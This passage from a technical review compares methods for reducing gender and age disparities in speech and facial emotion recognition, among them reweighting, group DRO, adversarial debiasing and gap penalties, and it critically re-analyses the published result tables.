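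A large network can cause the opposite problem, in which the weights stop mattering. Suppose it has memorised the training set and gives the right emotion a probability of 0.999 on every clip. The loss on an angry woman's clip is then 0.001, and multiplying that by 21 changes very little. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected the outputs early in training, but the effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

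Penalising large network parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments and got largely the same results, but found that L2 regularisation helped only when the training data were balanced, which is a problem because weights are used to deal with unbalanced data.

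Speech studies may partly avoid this problem. *EMO-Debias* freezes the speech encoder and trains only two linear layers on top of it, which limits how much the classifier can memorise. Fine-tuning the whole encoder would make it easier to memorise 12 clips.

### Downsampling

Downsampling balances the data by discarding clips. For each emotion, the developer keeps all the clips from the gender with fewer and randomly selects the same number from the other. This leaves 12 anger clips and two sadness clips per gender, and shrinks the whole fold from 1,776 clips to 166.

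Downsampling is crude but does surprisingly well on other tasks. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared methods on four benchmarks covering hair colour, bird species, sentence pairs and toxic comments. Each group was a combination of label and attribute, such as blond men. Averaged over the benchmarks, accuracy on the worst group was 73.5% for the baseline, 78.4% with group reweighting and 78.8% with downsampling. They recommend trying downsampling first because it is fast and stays stable in long training runs, whereas reweighting needs careful early stopping, before the network fits the rare items too closely.

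*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) also found that larger networks had higher worst-group error with reweighting but lower with downsampling. Downsampling removes the men's surplus angry clips from the training data, so the network can't use them as a shortcut.

Those results may not carry over to emotions, since two clips per gender are very little data for learning sadness. The smallest group in the hair-colour benchmark has 1,387 photographs. Results on the bird benchmark were good with only 56 images per group, but it has two classes and clear labels.

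### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Fixed weights assume that rare groups are the hard ones. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead measures which group has the highest loss and minimises that:

$$\min_\theta\, \max_g\, \mathcal{L}_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\mathcal{L}_g$ for the average loss on group $g$. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives an efficient algorithm for minimizing the largest group loss. The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. At each step it draws an item, multiplies the weight of that item's group by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the item's loss and $\eta$ a small step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then updates the network on that item, scaling the update by the group's weight.

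Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each, with losses of 1.2 and 0.3 and $\eta = 0.1$. After 20 draws from each group with the losses unchanged, the weights are 0.86 and 0.14. In practice, the first group's loss would fall as it gained weight, and the weights would settle.

Group DRO also fails when a network memorises its training data, because the training loss is then zero for every group and there is no worst group to prioritise. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to convergence with ordinary settings on the hair-colour task. It fitted essentially every training photograph, and accuracy on the worst test group was 41.1% for both the baseline and group DRO. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy was 25.0% for the baseline and 88.3% for group DRO, which lost about three points of average accuracy.

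Small groups tend to have a larger difference between training and test loss, so Sagawa and colleagues added a size adjustment:

$$\min_\theta\, \max_g \left(\mathcal{L}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right)$$

With $C = 4$, the adjustment is 1.15 for a group of 12 clips and 0.26 for a group of 240. The algorithm therefore keeps prioritizing the smaller group until its training loss is about 0.9 below the larger group's. On the bird benchmark, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. Setting $C$ too high shifts errors to the larger groups.

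Group DRO also scored three to six points higher than sampling every group equally often on the two image tasks. On sentence pairs, equal sampling scored slightly below the baseline (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%.

### Finding the neglected clips without group labels

Most emotion datasets have no reliable group labels, so several methods try to infer which items the network neglects. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks side by side and make one of them biased on purpose. The biased network uses a loss that amplifies whatever it already gets right:

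$$\mathrm{GCE} = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

In this formula, $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the labelled emotion, and $q$ is usually 0.7. The gradient equals that of ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by $p_y^{\,q}$. A clip therefore keeps 93% of its usual influence at $p_y = 0.9$ but only 20% at $p_y = 0.1$, so the biased network comes to rely on the easy pattern.

The second network trains with ordinary cross-entropy (CE), but each clip has a weight based on how badly the biased network (B) does on it compared with the second network (D):

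$$W = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_B}{\mathrm{CE}_B + \mathrm{CE}_D}$$

Suppose the biased network gives "angry" a probability of 0.9 for a clip of an angry man and 0.1 for a clip of an angry woman, and the second network gives 0.6 and 0.5. The man's clip gets a weight of 0.17 and the woman's 0.77.

Nam and colleagues' method assumes that the bias is easier to learn than the task. On images of digits where 99.5% of each digit had the same colour, it raised accuracy on a colour-balanced test from 35.3% to 63.4%. When they trained networks to name the colour instead of the digit, the link between colour and digit did almost no harm.

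Gender is probably easier to hear than emotion, but emotion labels can be ambiguous, unlike the labels of coloured digits. If raters split evenly between anger and disgust, the cross-entropy cannot fall below 0.69 for either network, so the clip gets a weight of about 0.5 whoever is speaking. Many of the clips that get extra weight may therefore be ambiguous ones from the majority group.

The weights are also modest. Only 83 of the 1,776 CREMA-D clips go against the gender pattern. If these clips all had a weight of 0.77 and the rest 0.17, they would make up 18% of the total weight, compared with 50% under inverse-frequency weighting.

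Another approach is to infer the groups. Lin and colleagues tried two versions. One used a pretrained model to predict each speaker's gender. The other used a speaker-verification network to turn each clip into an embedding, then used k-means to sort the embeddings into clusters of similar voices, which replaced gender in the weighting formulas.

Methods that train without group labels may still need them for choosing a model. Idrissi and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, when they chose settings and when to stop training by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. A small validation set with group labels may therefore be more useful than group labels for the whole training set.

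### Thirteen methods compared

*EMO-Debias* tests these ideas against each other. It covers 13 methods on MSP-Podcast and CREMA-D, with two frozen speech encoders, WavLM and XLSR. The researchers skewed the training and development sets by gender within each emotion, following and exaggerating the natural pattern, and left the test sets' gender mix alone. With WavLM and no fairness step, the skew had this effect:

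| Women to men, or men to women | MSP-Podcast macro-F1 | MSP-Podcast TPR gap | CREMA-D macro-F1 | CREMA-D TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 1:5 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 1:10 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 1:20 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| 1:40 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.31 |

Macro-F1 on MSP-Podcast barely changed while the TPR gap more than doubled, so a developer watching only macro-F1 would have missed the problem. Some disparity remained even when the training data were balanced 1:1, though part of it is probably noise.

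The main comparison uses the 1:20 skew. Besides the methods described so far, it includes:

- A gap penalty, which adds the TPR and FPR gaps to the loss.
- One or three adversaries, which are extra networks that try to detect gender while the main model learns to hide it.
- BLIND, in which a helper network predicts either the speaker's gender or the main model's success, and clips with confident predictions count less.
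- "Signal is harder", a close relative of learning from failure with a different weight.
- Feature swapping, which combines one clip's emotion features with another's bias features.
- Low-variance regularisation, which pulls the embeddings of clips with the same emotion together.

The last five rows of each table need no gender labels in training. The results with WavLM were:

| Method | Podcast macro-F1 | Podcast TPR gap | Podcast FPR gap | Podcast DP gap | CREMA-D macro-F1 | CREMA-D TPR gap | CREMA-D FPR gap | CREMA-D DP gap |
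|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| One adversary | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Three adversaries | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Gap penalty | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Downsampling | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
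| Reweighting | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| BLIND, gender labels | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Group DRO | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Group DRO, size-adjusted | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| BLIND, no labels | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Learning from failure | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
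| Low variance | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Signal is harder | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Feature swapping | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The results with XLSR were:

| Method | Podcast macro-F1 | Podcast TPR gap | Podcast FPR gap | Podcast DP gap | CREMA-D macro-F1 | CREMA-D TPR gap | CREMA-D FPR gap | CREMA-D DP gap |
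|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| One adversary | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Three adversaries | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Gap penalty | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Downsampling | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
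| Reweighting | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| BLIND, gender labels | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Group DRO | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Group DRO, size-adjusted | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| BLIND, no labels | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Learning from failure | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
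| Low variance | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Signal is harder | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Feature swapping | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Reweighting worked best overall. On MSP-Podcast with WavLM, it cut the TPR gap from 0.19 to 0.08, the same gap that training on balanced data produced. On CREMA-D, it cut the gap by about 40% with either encoder and barely changed macro-F1.

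Reweighting caused only minimal drops in macro-F1 and accuracy on CREMA-D. On MSP-Podcast, the more natural of the two datasets, macro-F1 fell from 0.43 to 0.37 with WavLM and from 0.41 to 0.36 with XLSR, a loss of 12% to 14%. Training on balanced data gave 0.41 with the same gap, so reweighting did not fully make up for the missing clips. The paper's conclusion that reweighting brings only minimal drops therefore holds on CREMA-D but not on MSP-Podcast.

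The paper's accuracy measure hides this loss. Accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.75 under reweighting, but it counts every emotion correctly left out as a success, so a classifier that outputs fewer emotions per clip can score higher while missing more of the rare ones. The gap may therefore have narrowed partly through levelling down, in which the better-served group gets worse results. *EMO-Debias* reports the gaps between genders but not each gender's rates, so its tables can't show whether this happened.

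Downsampling gave similarly small gaps but lowered macro-F1 more, to 0.35 on MSP-Podcast. Size-adjusted group DRO lowered it less. With XLSR, it cut the TPR gap on MSP-Podcast from 0.18 to 0.14 and kept macro-F1 at 0.42.

Group DRO may have helped less than reweighting because the speech benchmark defines groups by gender alone, whereas Sagawa and colleagues define them by combinations of attribute and label. In the CREMA-D fold, 287 of the 357 women's clips show fear, happiness or sadness, and 1,406 of the 1,419 men's clips show anger, disgust or neutrality. A network that relies on gender can therefore achieve a fairly low loss for both genders while misclassifying most of the angry women's clips, since there are only 12 of them.

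With WavLM, the adversaries cut the DP gap by 50% to 75% but more than doubled the TPR gap, perhaps because hiding gender also disturbed the cues to emotion.

Among the methods that don't use gender labels, the lowest TPR gap on MSP-Podcast with WavLM was 0.18, compared with 0.19 for the baseline. The paper recommends low-variance regularisation when gender labels are unavailable, but with XLSR that method widened the TPR gap on MSP-Podcast from 0.18 to 0.25. It also says that learning from failure beat the baseline on every fairness measure, yet on CREMA-D with WavLM three of the four measures match the baseline to two decimals. The tables have no error bars, and differences of 0.01 are too small to interpret when a random guesser has a TPR gap of 0.06 on CREMA-D.

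### Guessed genders and clusters of voices

The clustering study by Lin and colleagues shows what is lost when the group labels are guesses. Its WavLM results on CREMA-D match the benchmark's to two decimals wherever the methods overlap, so the two papers should count as one experiment there. For reweighting, the results were:

| Source of the groups | Macro-F1 | TPR gap (gender) | DP gap (gender) |
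|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no groups | 0.651 | 0.278 | 0.103 |
| True gender | 0.646 | 0.171 | 0.061 |
| Guessed gender | 0.647 | 0.197 | 0.071 |
| 16 voice clusters | 0.642 | 0.237 | 0.091 |

The gender model classified 94.4% of clips correctly. If its errors were equally common for men and women, it would label about 13 of the 240 angry men as women, and correctly label about 11 of the 12 angry women. Real women would then carry about 23% of the weight on anger instead of 50%. Reweighting with guessed genders still kept about three-quarters of the improvement, which suggests that even rough group labels are useful.

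Clusters also dilute the weights. If the angry women fall into four of the 16 clusters and every cluster carries the same total weight, women get a quarter of it. The clusters separate men from women quite well, but the algorithm has no information that gender is the difference that matters.

Cluster-based reweighting does not require the developer to choose one attribute. Lin and colleagues also measured gaps by race and age, and reweighting with 16 clusters cut the TPR gap from 0.183 to 0.147 for race and from 0.153 to 0.140 for age. With 32 clusters, the gaps fell only to 0.172 and 0.150. Some test folds had only about 80 clips of Asian speakers across six emotions, so this is weak evidence that the method helps with attributes nobody labelled.

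### Weighting older faces

Gaya-Morey and colleagues applied their weights to 257,168 AffectNet images, with ages estimated by software. They fine-tuned three networks: the small MobileNetV3, with 5.5 million parameters, and the much larger Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, with about 88 million each. Their baseline already balanced the emotions, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of age. They tested on posed photographs whose subjects' ages were known, with 114 images of people aged 60 or over for each of six expressions. The table gives macro-F1 before and after weighting:

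| Network | Children | Adults | People aged 60 or over | Gap between adults and older people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 0.778 → 0.757 | 0.831 → 0.804 | 0.733 → 0.762 | 0.098 → 0.042 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.744 → 0.759 | 0.826 → 0.842 | 0.754 → 0.804 | 0.073 → 0.037 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.781 → 0.770 | 0.845 → 0.852 | 0.753 → 0.814 | 0.092 → 0.038 |

With ConvNeXt, scores rose six points for older people and did not fall for adults. MobileNetV3 narrowed its gap the most of the three networks, by 0.056, but it is the wrong choice because about half of that came from lower scores for adults, and children's scores also fell by two points.

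The smaller network has less capacity to fit every group, so giving one group extra weight is more likely to worsen performance on another. In the larger networks, the effect of weighting did not fade during training, as it did in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, possibly because training stopped after at most 20 passes through the data.

Most of the improvement for older people came on neutral faces, which the baseline often classified as angry or sad. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and folds resemble signs of those expressions in younger faces. If so, the weights helped because AffectNet contains enough older neutral faces for a model to learn the difference, whereas 12 clips would hardly be enough. With ConvNeXt, performance fell slightly on older people's fear, disgust and anger.

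The older test faces all come from one dataset, FACES, while the adult faces come from five. Part of the measured gap could therefore reflect differences between the datasets. FACES also contains younger adults, so comparing age groups within it would separate the effect of age from differences between datasets.

### Weights and wrong labels

Reweighting is best suited to training data in which a group is linked to an emotion, because the weights can remove that link exactly. It helps an underrepresented group only when that group has enough varied examples for the model to learn from.

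Reweighting cannot correct wrong labels. In the earlier example with reference labels, raters marked 60 women and 120 men as angry, so the independence weights are 1.5 for each of those women and 0.75 for each of those men. The weighted share of people labeled angry is then the same for both genders, which offsets the raters' greater readiness to see anger in men. But the 40 angry women whom raters missed are still labeled not angry in the training set, and a third of the weight on men labeled angry still falls on men who were not angry.

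Weighting can make wrong labels in small groups more harmful. If raters mislabelled three of the 12 clips of angry women, those three would carry an eighth of the weight on anger, as much as 60 clips of angry men.

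## Removing or using group information inside the model

Reweighting changes how much each clip counts, but the network can still use a speaker's gender in any way that lowers the loss. Other methods change how the network uses such group information. One removes it from the encoder's features so that the emotion layer cannot use it. The opposite approach supplies group labels, either as an extra input or as a second prediction target, so that the network can interpret the same face or voice differently depending on the person's group.

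### Hiding the group

Adversarial training hides the group by setting two networks against each other. The adversary is a small classifier that takes the encoder's features for a clip and predicts the speaker's gender. The encoder learns to recognise emotions and, at the same time, to make the adversary fail. If $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_a$ are the parameters of the encoder, the emotion layer and the adversary, the objective is:

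$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_y}\;\max_{\theta_a}\;\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{emotion}}(\theta_f,\theta_y)-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}(\theta_f,\theta_a)$$

A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary trains both at once. It passes the features forward unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by $-\lambda$, so the encoder's update with learning rate $\mu$ is:

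$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f-\mu\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{emotion}}}{\partial\theta_f}-\lambda\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}}{\partial\theta_f}\right)$$

Suppose the emotion loss has a gradient of 0.2 for one encoder parameter, and the gender loss has a gradient of 0.5. With $\lambda=0.1$, the combined gradient is $0.2 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.15$, and the parameter moves in the direction that improves emotion recognition. With $\lambda=1$, it is $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$, and the parameter moves the other way, which makes gender harder to recognize but worsens emotion recognition. *Speaker-invariant affective representation learning via adversarial training* uses the same technique to remove the speaker's identity.

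An encoder can also raise the adversary's loss by making it confidently wrong, with women's features resembling men's and vice versa, which leaves gender fully recoverable. The disentangled approach avoids this by replacing the reversed loss with a confusion loss. For an attribute with $|S|$ groups, to which the adversary gives probabilities $p_s$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}=-\sum_{s}\frac{1}{|S|}\log p_s$$

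For two genders, this loss is lowest (0.69) when the adversary gives each a probability of 50%, and it rises to 1.20 when the adversary gives either one 90%.

Distribution alignment compares the groups' features directly, usually with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let $a$ and $a'$ be the embeddings of two younger faces, $b$ and $b'$ those of two older faces, and $k$ a measure of similarity:

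$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

The distance is large when faces resemble others of their own age group more than those of the other group, and zero when the two sets of embeddings have the same distribution. Kolahdouzi and Etemad (2023), in *Toward Fair Facial Expression Recognition with Improved Distribution Alignment*, add this distance to the training loss along with an adversarial loss. They estimate each group's average with a shrinkage method, which accepts a little bias in exchange for less noise and so suits groups with few faces. *Advancing Fair Facial Expression Recognition*, a dissertation from Queen's University in Canada, reports that this kind of loss made classifiers fairer on RAF-DB and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The dissertation also treats attractiveness as a group attribute, which earlier work on expressions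 had not done.

### Supplying the group

An attribute-aware network receives the person's group as an input. In the version that Xu and colleagues tested on faces, a small layer $W$ turns the group labels $s$ into a list of numbers as long as the image features $\phi(x)$, and the network adds the two lists. If $u_k$ holds the final layer's weights for emotion $k$, the raw score is, apart from a constant:

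$$z_k=u_k\cdot\phi(x)+u_k\cdot Ws$$

Group membership therefore only shifts each emotion's score by a fixed amount. The network can require stronger evidence of anger from one group than from another, but it cannot learn that a furrowed brow means something different on an older face, except through features it already extracts from the image.

Giving a classifier group information can make a disparity worse. In the face data that Hosseini and colleagues pooled, 10.6% of men's faces and 3.7% of women's are labeled "angry". If a network that is given the person's gender assigns an ambiguous expression on a man's face a 50% chance of being angry, it should assign the same expression on a woman's face about 24%, so it will miss more angry women. A developer who supplies the group would do well to balance the labels across genders first.

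Another way to use group information is to train the network to predict the group as a second task. The loss becomes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{emotion}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}}$, which is the adversarial loss with the sign of the group term reversed, and the encoder learns features that carry information about both emotion and group. Gaya-Morey and colleagues tried this with age as the second task in their study of older faces. The network needs group labels only during training.

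The two strategies can also work in sequence. Chien and Lee (2023), in *Achieving Fair Speech Emotion Recognition via Perceptual Fairness*, first use an adversary to remove bias due to the raters' gender from a speech model's features. The user then chooses which gender's judgments the model should reproduce.

### Hiding and supplying compared on faces

*Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, a 2020 study by Xu and colleagues, compared the strategies directly and set the pattern for later work. They trained three versions of a ResNet-18 on 11,512 images from RAF-DB: a baseline, an attribute-aware network and a disentangled network that hides gender, race and age. They trained each version with and without ordinary augmentation and tested it on 2,876 images.

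The fairness score is the worst-served group's mean accuracy across emotions divided by the best-served group's, so 100% means no gap.

| Attribute | Baseline, no augmentation | Baseline, augmented | Attribute-aware, augmented | Disentangled, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.3% | 97.6% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Race | 88.1% | 88.8% | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Age | 77.7% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 81.4% |
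| Gender and race combined | 76.7% | 74.8% | 85.3% | 87.7% |

Augmentation raised the baseline's mean accuracy per emotion from 65.3% to 73.8% but hardly changed the fairness scores. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) found something similar on seven image datasets that did not involve emotions. Random transformations improved results for both groups on all seven, but the gap between the groups grew slightly on five.

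The disentangled network had the highest score on every attribute, and Xu and colleagues conclude that it is the best of the three for reducing bias. However, part of its advantage comes from levelling down. Its age score rose from 75.8% to 81.4%, but accuracy for people aged 70 and over rose only from 60.8% to 62.2%. Most of the rise in the score came from lower accuracy for the best-served group, children under four, which fell from 80.2% to 65.0%. The combined score improved in much the same way. Accuracy rose from 65.6% to 69.0% for Asian women, the worst-served group, and fell from 87.6% to 74.6% for African-American women.

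Without augmentation, the disentangled network was less accurate than the baseline for both genders, all three races and every age band except the oldest, where it gained 0.3 points. Its age score still rose, from 77.7% to 82.1%.

The test set is also too small to rank the methods by their age scores. It has two angry faces of children under four, and each emotion counts for a seventh of the mean, so misclassifying one of those faces lowers that group's mean by about 7 points. Among people aged 70 or over, misclassifying one fearful or angry face lowers it by about 5. The attribute-aware network's poor age score could therefore be due to one or two misclassified photographs. On gender and race, it trails the disentangled network by 0.3 points or less.

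On CelebA, the task was to tell smiling from non-smiling faces. All six networks were about 93% accurate, and their fairness scores ranged from 95.5% to 98.3%, so there was little for either strategy to improve. Xu and colleagues suggest that these methods matter more when groups are unevenly represented and the task is harder.

Rizvi, Seth and Narang (2024), in *Balancing the Scales*, extended the hiding strategy on RAF-DB. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each face and reconstructs it, against an adversary trained to identify the person's group from the compressed version. Accuracy averaged across emotions was 76.1%, compared with 74.8% for the disentangled network, and accuracy for people aged 70 and over was 70.1%. They report a race score of 94.2%, but their group accuracies give 97.9%. Their comparison figures also take the best result for each age band from different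 versions of Xu and colleagues' network, so no single earlier model achieved all of them.

### Why hiding gender can backfire

Pitch is a cue to both gender and anger. Suppose women in a dataset speak at about 200 hertz when neutral and 250 when angry, and men at 120 and 150. An encoder that discards pitch hides gender but loses a cue to anger. An encoder that measures how far each voice rises above its normal pitch keeps the cue, because anger raises pitch by a quarter in both genders. But it has to estimate the speaker's normal pitch from a short clip, and that estimate largely reflects gender. The encoder would therefore have to use gender information internally before removing it from its features.

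Even when gender is successfully hidden, error rates can still differ between women and men. If women's and men's features have exactly the same distribution, any emotion layer on top produces the same output rates for both, so the DP gap is zero. But angry women's features could match those of neutral men rather than angry men, and the classifier would then miss anger in one gender and raise false alerts in the other. This may be what happened in *EMO-Debias*, where an adversary cut the DP gap on MSP-Podcast from 0.12 to 0.03 while the TPR gap rose from 0.19 to 0.52, though the paper attributes this to the disruption of links between emotions that occur together.

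An adversary that is also given the emotion label can avoid this problem, because it penalises differences between women and men with the same label. Gorrostieta, Lotfian and colleagues (2019) built one in *Gender de-biasing in speech emotion recognition*, an early study of MSP-Podcast. Their model predicted arousal on a seven-point scale, and the adversary inferred the speaker's gender from that prediction and a label of high or low arousal. They also removed the part of the emotion gradient that would have helped the adversary.

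Women made up 18% of the training clips but 67% of the test clips. The researchers measured agreement with raters by concordance correlation, which is 1 when predictions match the ratings exactly. The baseline scored 0.684 overall, and its score was 0.234 lower for women than for men. With the adversary, the score was 0.072 higher for women than for men, but the overall score fell to 0.518. If the overall score is roughly the average over speakers, the score for women also fell, from about 0.61 to 0.54. Training was also unstable, and results varied widely between random seeds.

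### Penalising the gap

A simpler way to change the training is to add the gap itself to the loss, with no adversary. Gorrostieta and colleagues also tested this, using the difference in recall between men ($m$) and women ($f$) for low-arousal and high-arousal clips:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{emotion}}+\alpha\left(\lvert r_{\text{low},m}-r_{\text{low},f}\rvert+\lvert r_{\text{high},m}-r_{\text{high},f}\rvert\right)$$

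This reduced the gap in concordance from 0.234 to 0.171 and lowered the overall score only from 0.684 to 0.661. It narrowed the gap less than the adversary did, but its results were much more consistent between seeds.

The penalty has two weaknesses. First, each batch of training clips gives only a noisy estimate of the gap. With 200 clips per batch and 18% women, a batch contains about 36 women. If half of those clips are high-arousal, recall on them has a standard error of about 11 points, so the penalty often responds to chance variation. Second, levelling down also reduces the penalty. Tan and colleagues tested a gap penalty on their seven datasets after tuning it and the baseline separately. The penalty scored well on demographic parity and equalised odds, but it did not improve accuracy for both groups on any dataset, and it made both groups worse off on five.

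### ERM-MinMaxGAP

Pang and colleagues applied a gap penalty to a speech language model, Qwen2-Audio, and to three languages at once. (ERM, for empirical risk minimisation, is the technical name for ordinary training on the average loss.) For each language $\ell$, they take the difference between the average losses for female and male speakers and penalise only the largest:

$$\Delta_{\max}=\max_{\ell}\,\lvert\mathcal{L}_{\ell,F}-\mathcal{L}_{\ell,M}\rvert \qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ERM}}+\lambda\,\Delta_{\max}^2$$

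If the gaps are 0.05 in English, 0.10 in German and 0.30 in Japanese, only the Japanese gap counts, and it adds $0.09\lambda$ to the loss. Averaging over languages would let the two smaller gaps mask it.

The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero, so the model can learn the task first. At each check on the development data, it changes with the gap $\Delta_{\text{dev}}$ measured there:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left(\lambda+0.5\,(\Delta_{\text{dev}}-0.02),\;0,\;10\right)$$

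With a development gap of 0.22, for example, the weight rises by 0.1 at each check.

The MELD-ST benchmark has 29,252 clips of television dialogue in seven emotion classes. The Japanese and German clips parallel English ones and have the same emotion labels. Pang and colleagues assigned each speaker's gender by hand from the video, the audio and the cast list. They fine-tuned the model once on speech alone and once on speech with a transcript. In the table, weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each emotion, weighted by how common the emotion is, and all figures are percentages or percentage points.

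| Training | Input | Weighted F1 | Accuracy | TPR gap | FPR gap | F1 gap | Accuracy gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | Speech | 34.9 | 33.3 | 9.8 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Speech | 47.5 | 46.1 | 11.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| ERM-MinMaxGAP | Speech | 51.4 | 54.3 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| None (original model) | Speech and text | 34.6 | 30.8 | 8.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
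| Ordinary fine-tuning | Speech and text | 56.1 | 54.8 | 9.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| ERM-MinMaxGAP | Speech and text | 57.7 | 58.7 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The paper's headline gains in weighted F1, 5.5 points on speech alone and 5.0 points with text, compare ERM-MinMaxGAP with GPT-4o-mini's audio version, which had no training on this dataset. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the gains are 3.9 points on speech alone and 1.6 points with text. The penalty clearly reduced the TPR gap, but the other three gaps widened with both kinds of input, and the average gap rose slightly with text.

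The results also differ by language. On German speech, ERM-MinMaxGAP had a TPR gap of only 3.1 points, but its accuracy gap of 9.2 points was the largest of the six models compared. Penalizing the loss gap does not necessarily narrow the accuracy gap, because the loss also depends on the model's confidence.

When Pang and colleagues fixed the penalty weight $\lambda$ at 1 on speech alone, the average gap fell to 3.7 points, but weighted F1 fell to 32.7, below the original model's. With $\lambda$ at 10, the gap was 2.5 points and weighted F1 was 29.7. The adaptive weight avoided this drop in F1, probably because it stayed small while the model was learning. It is less clear why it also beat ordinary fine-tuning on accuracy by eight points, since a fairness penalty normally makes the task harder. The paper reports only one random seed, so part of that difference may be luck. One of its comparisons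 also looks like a copying error, because all seven speech-only figures are identical to two decimals whether or not the loss squares the gap. Two separate training runs would almost never produce that.

Adding a transcript did not reliably make the untuned models fairer, and its effect depended on the language. For the original Qwen2-Audio, the transcript narrowed the average gap in German and Japanese but widened it from 3.5 to 5.6 points in English.

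### The effect of the optimiser

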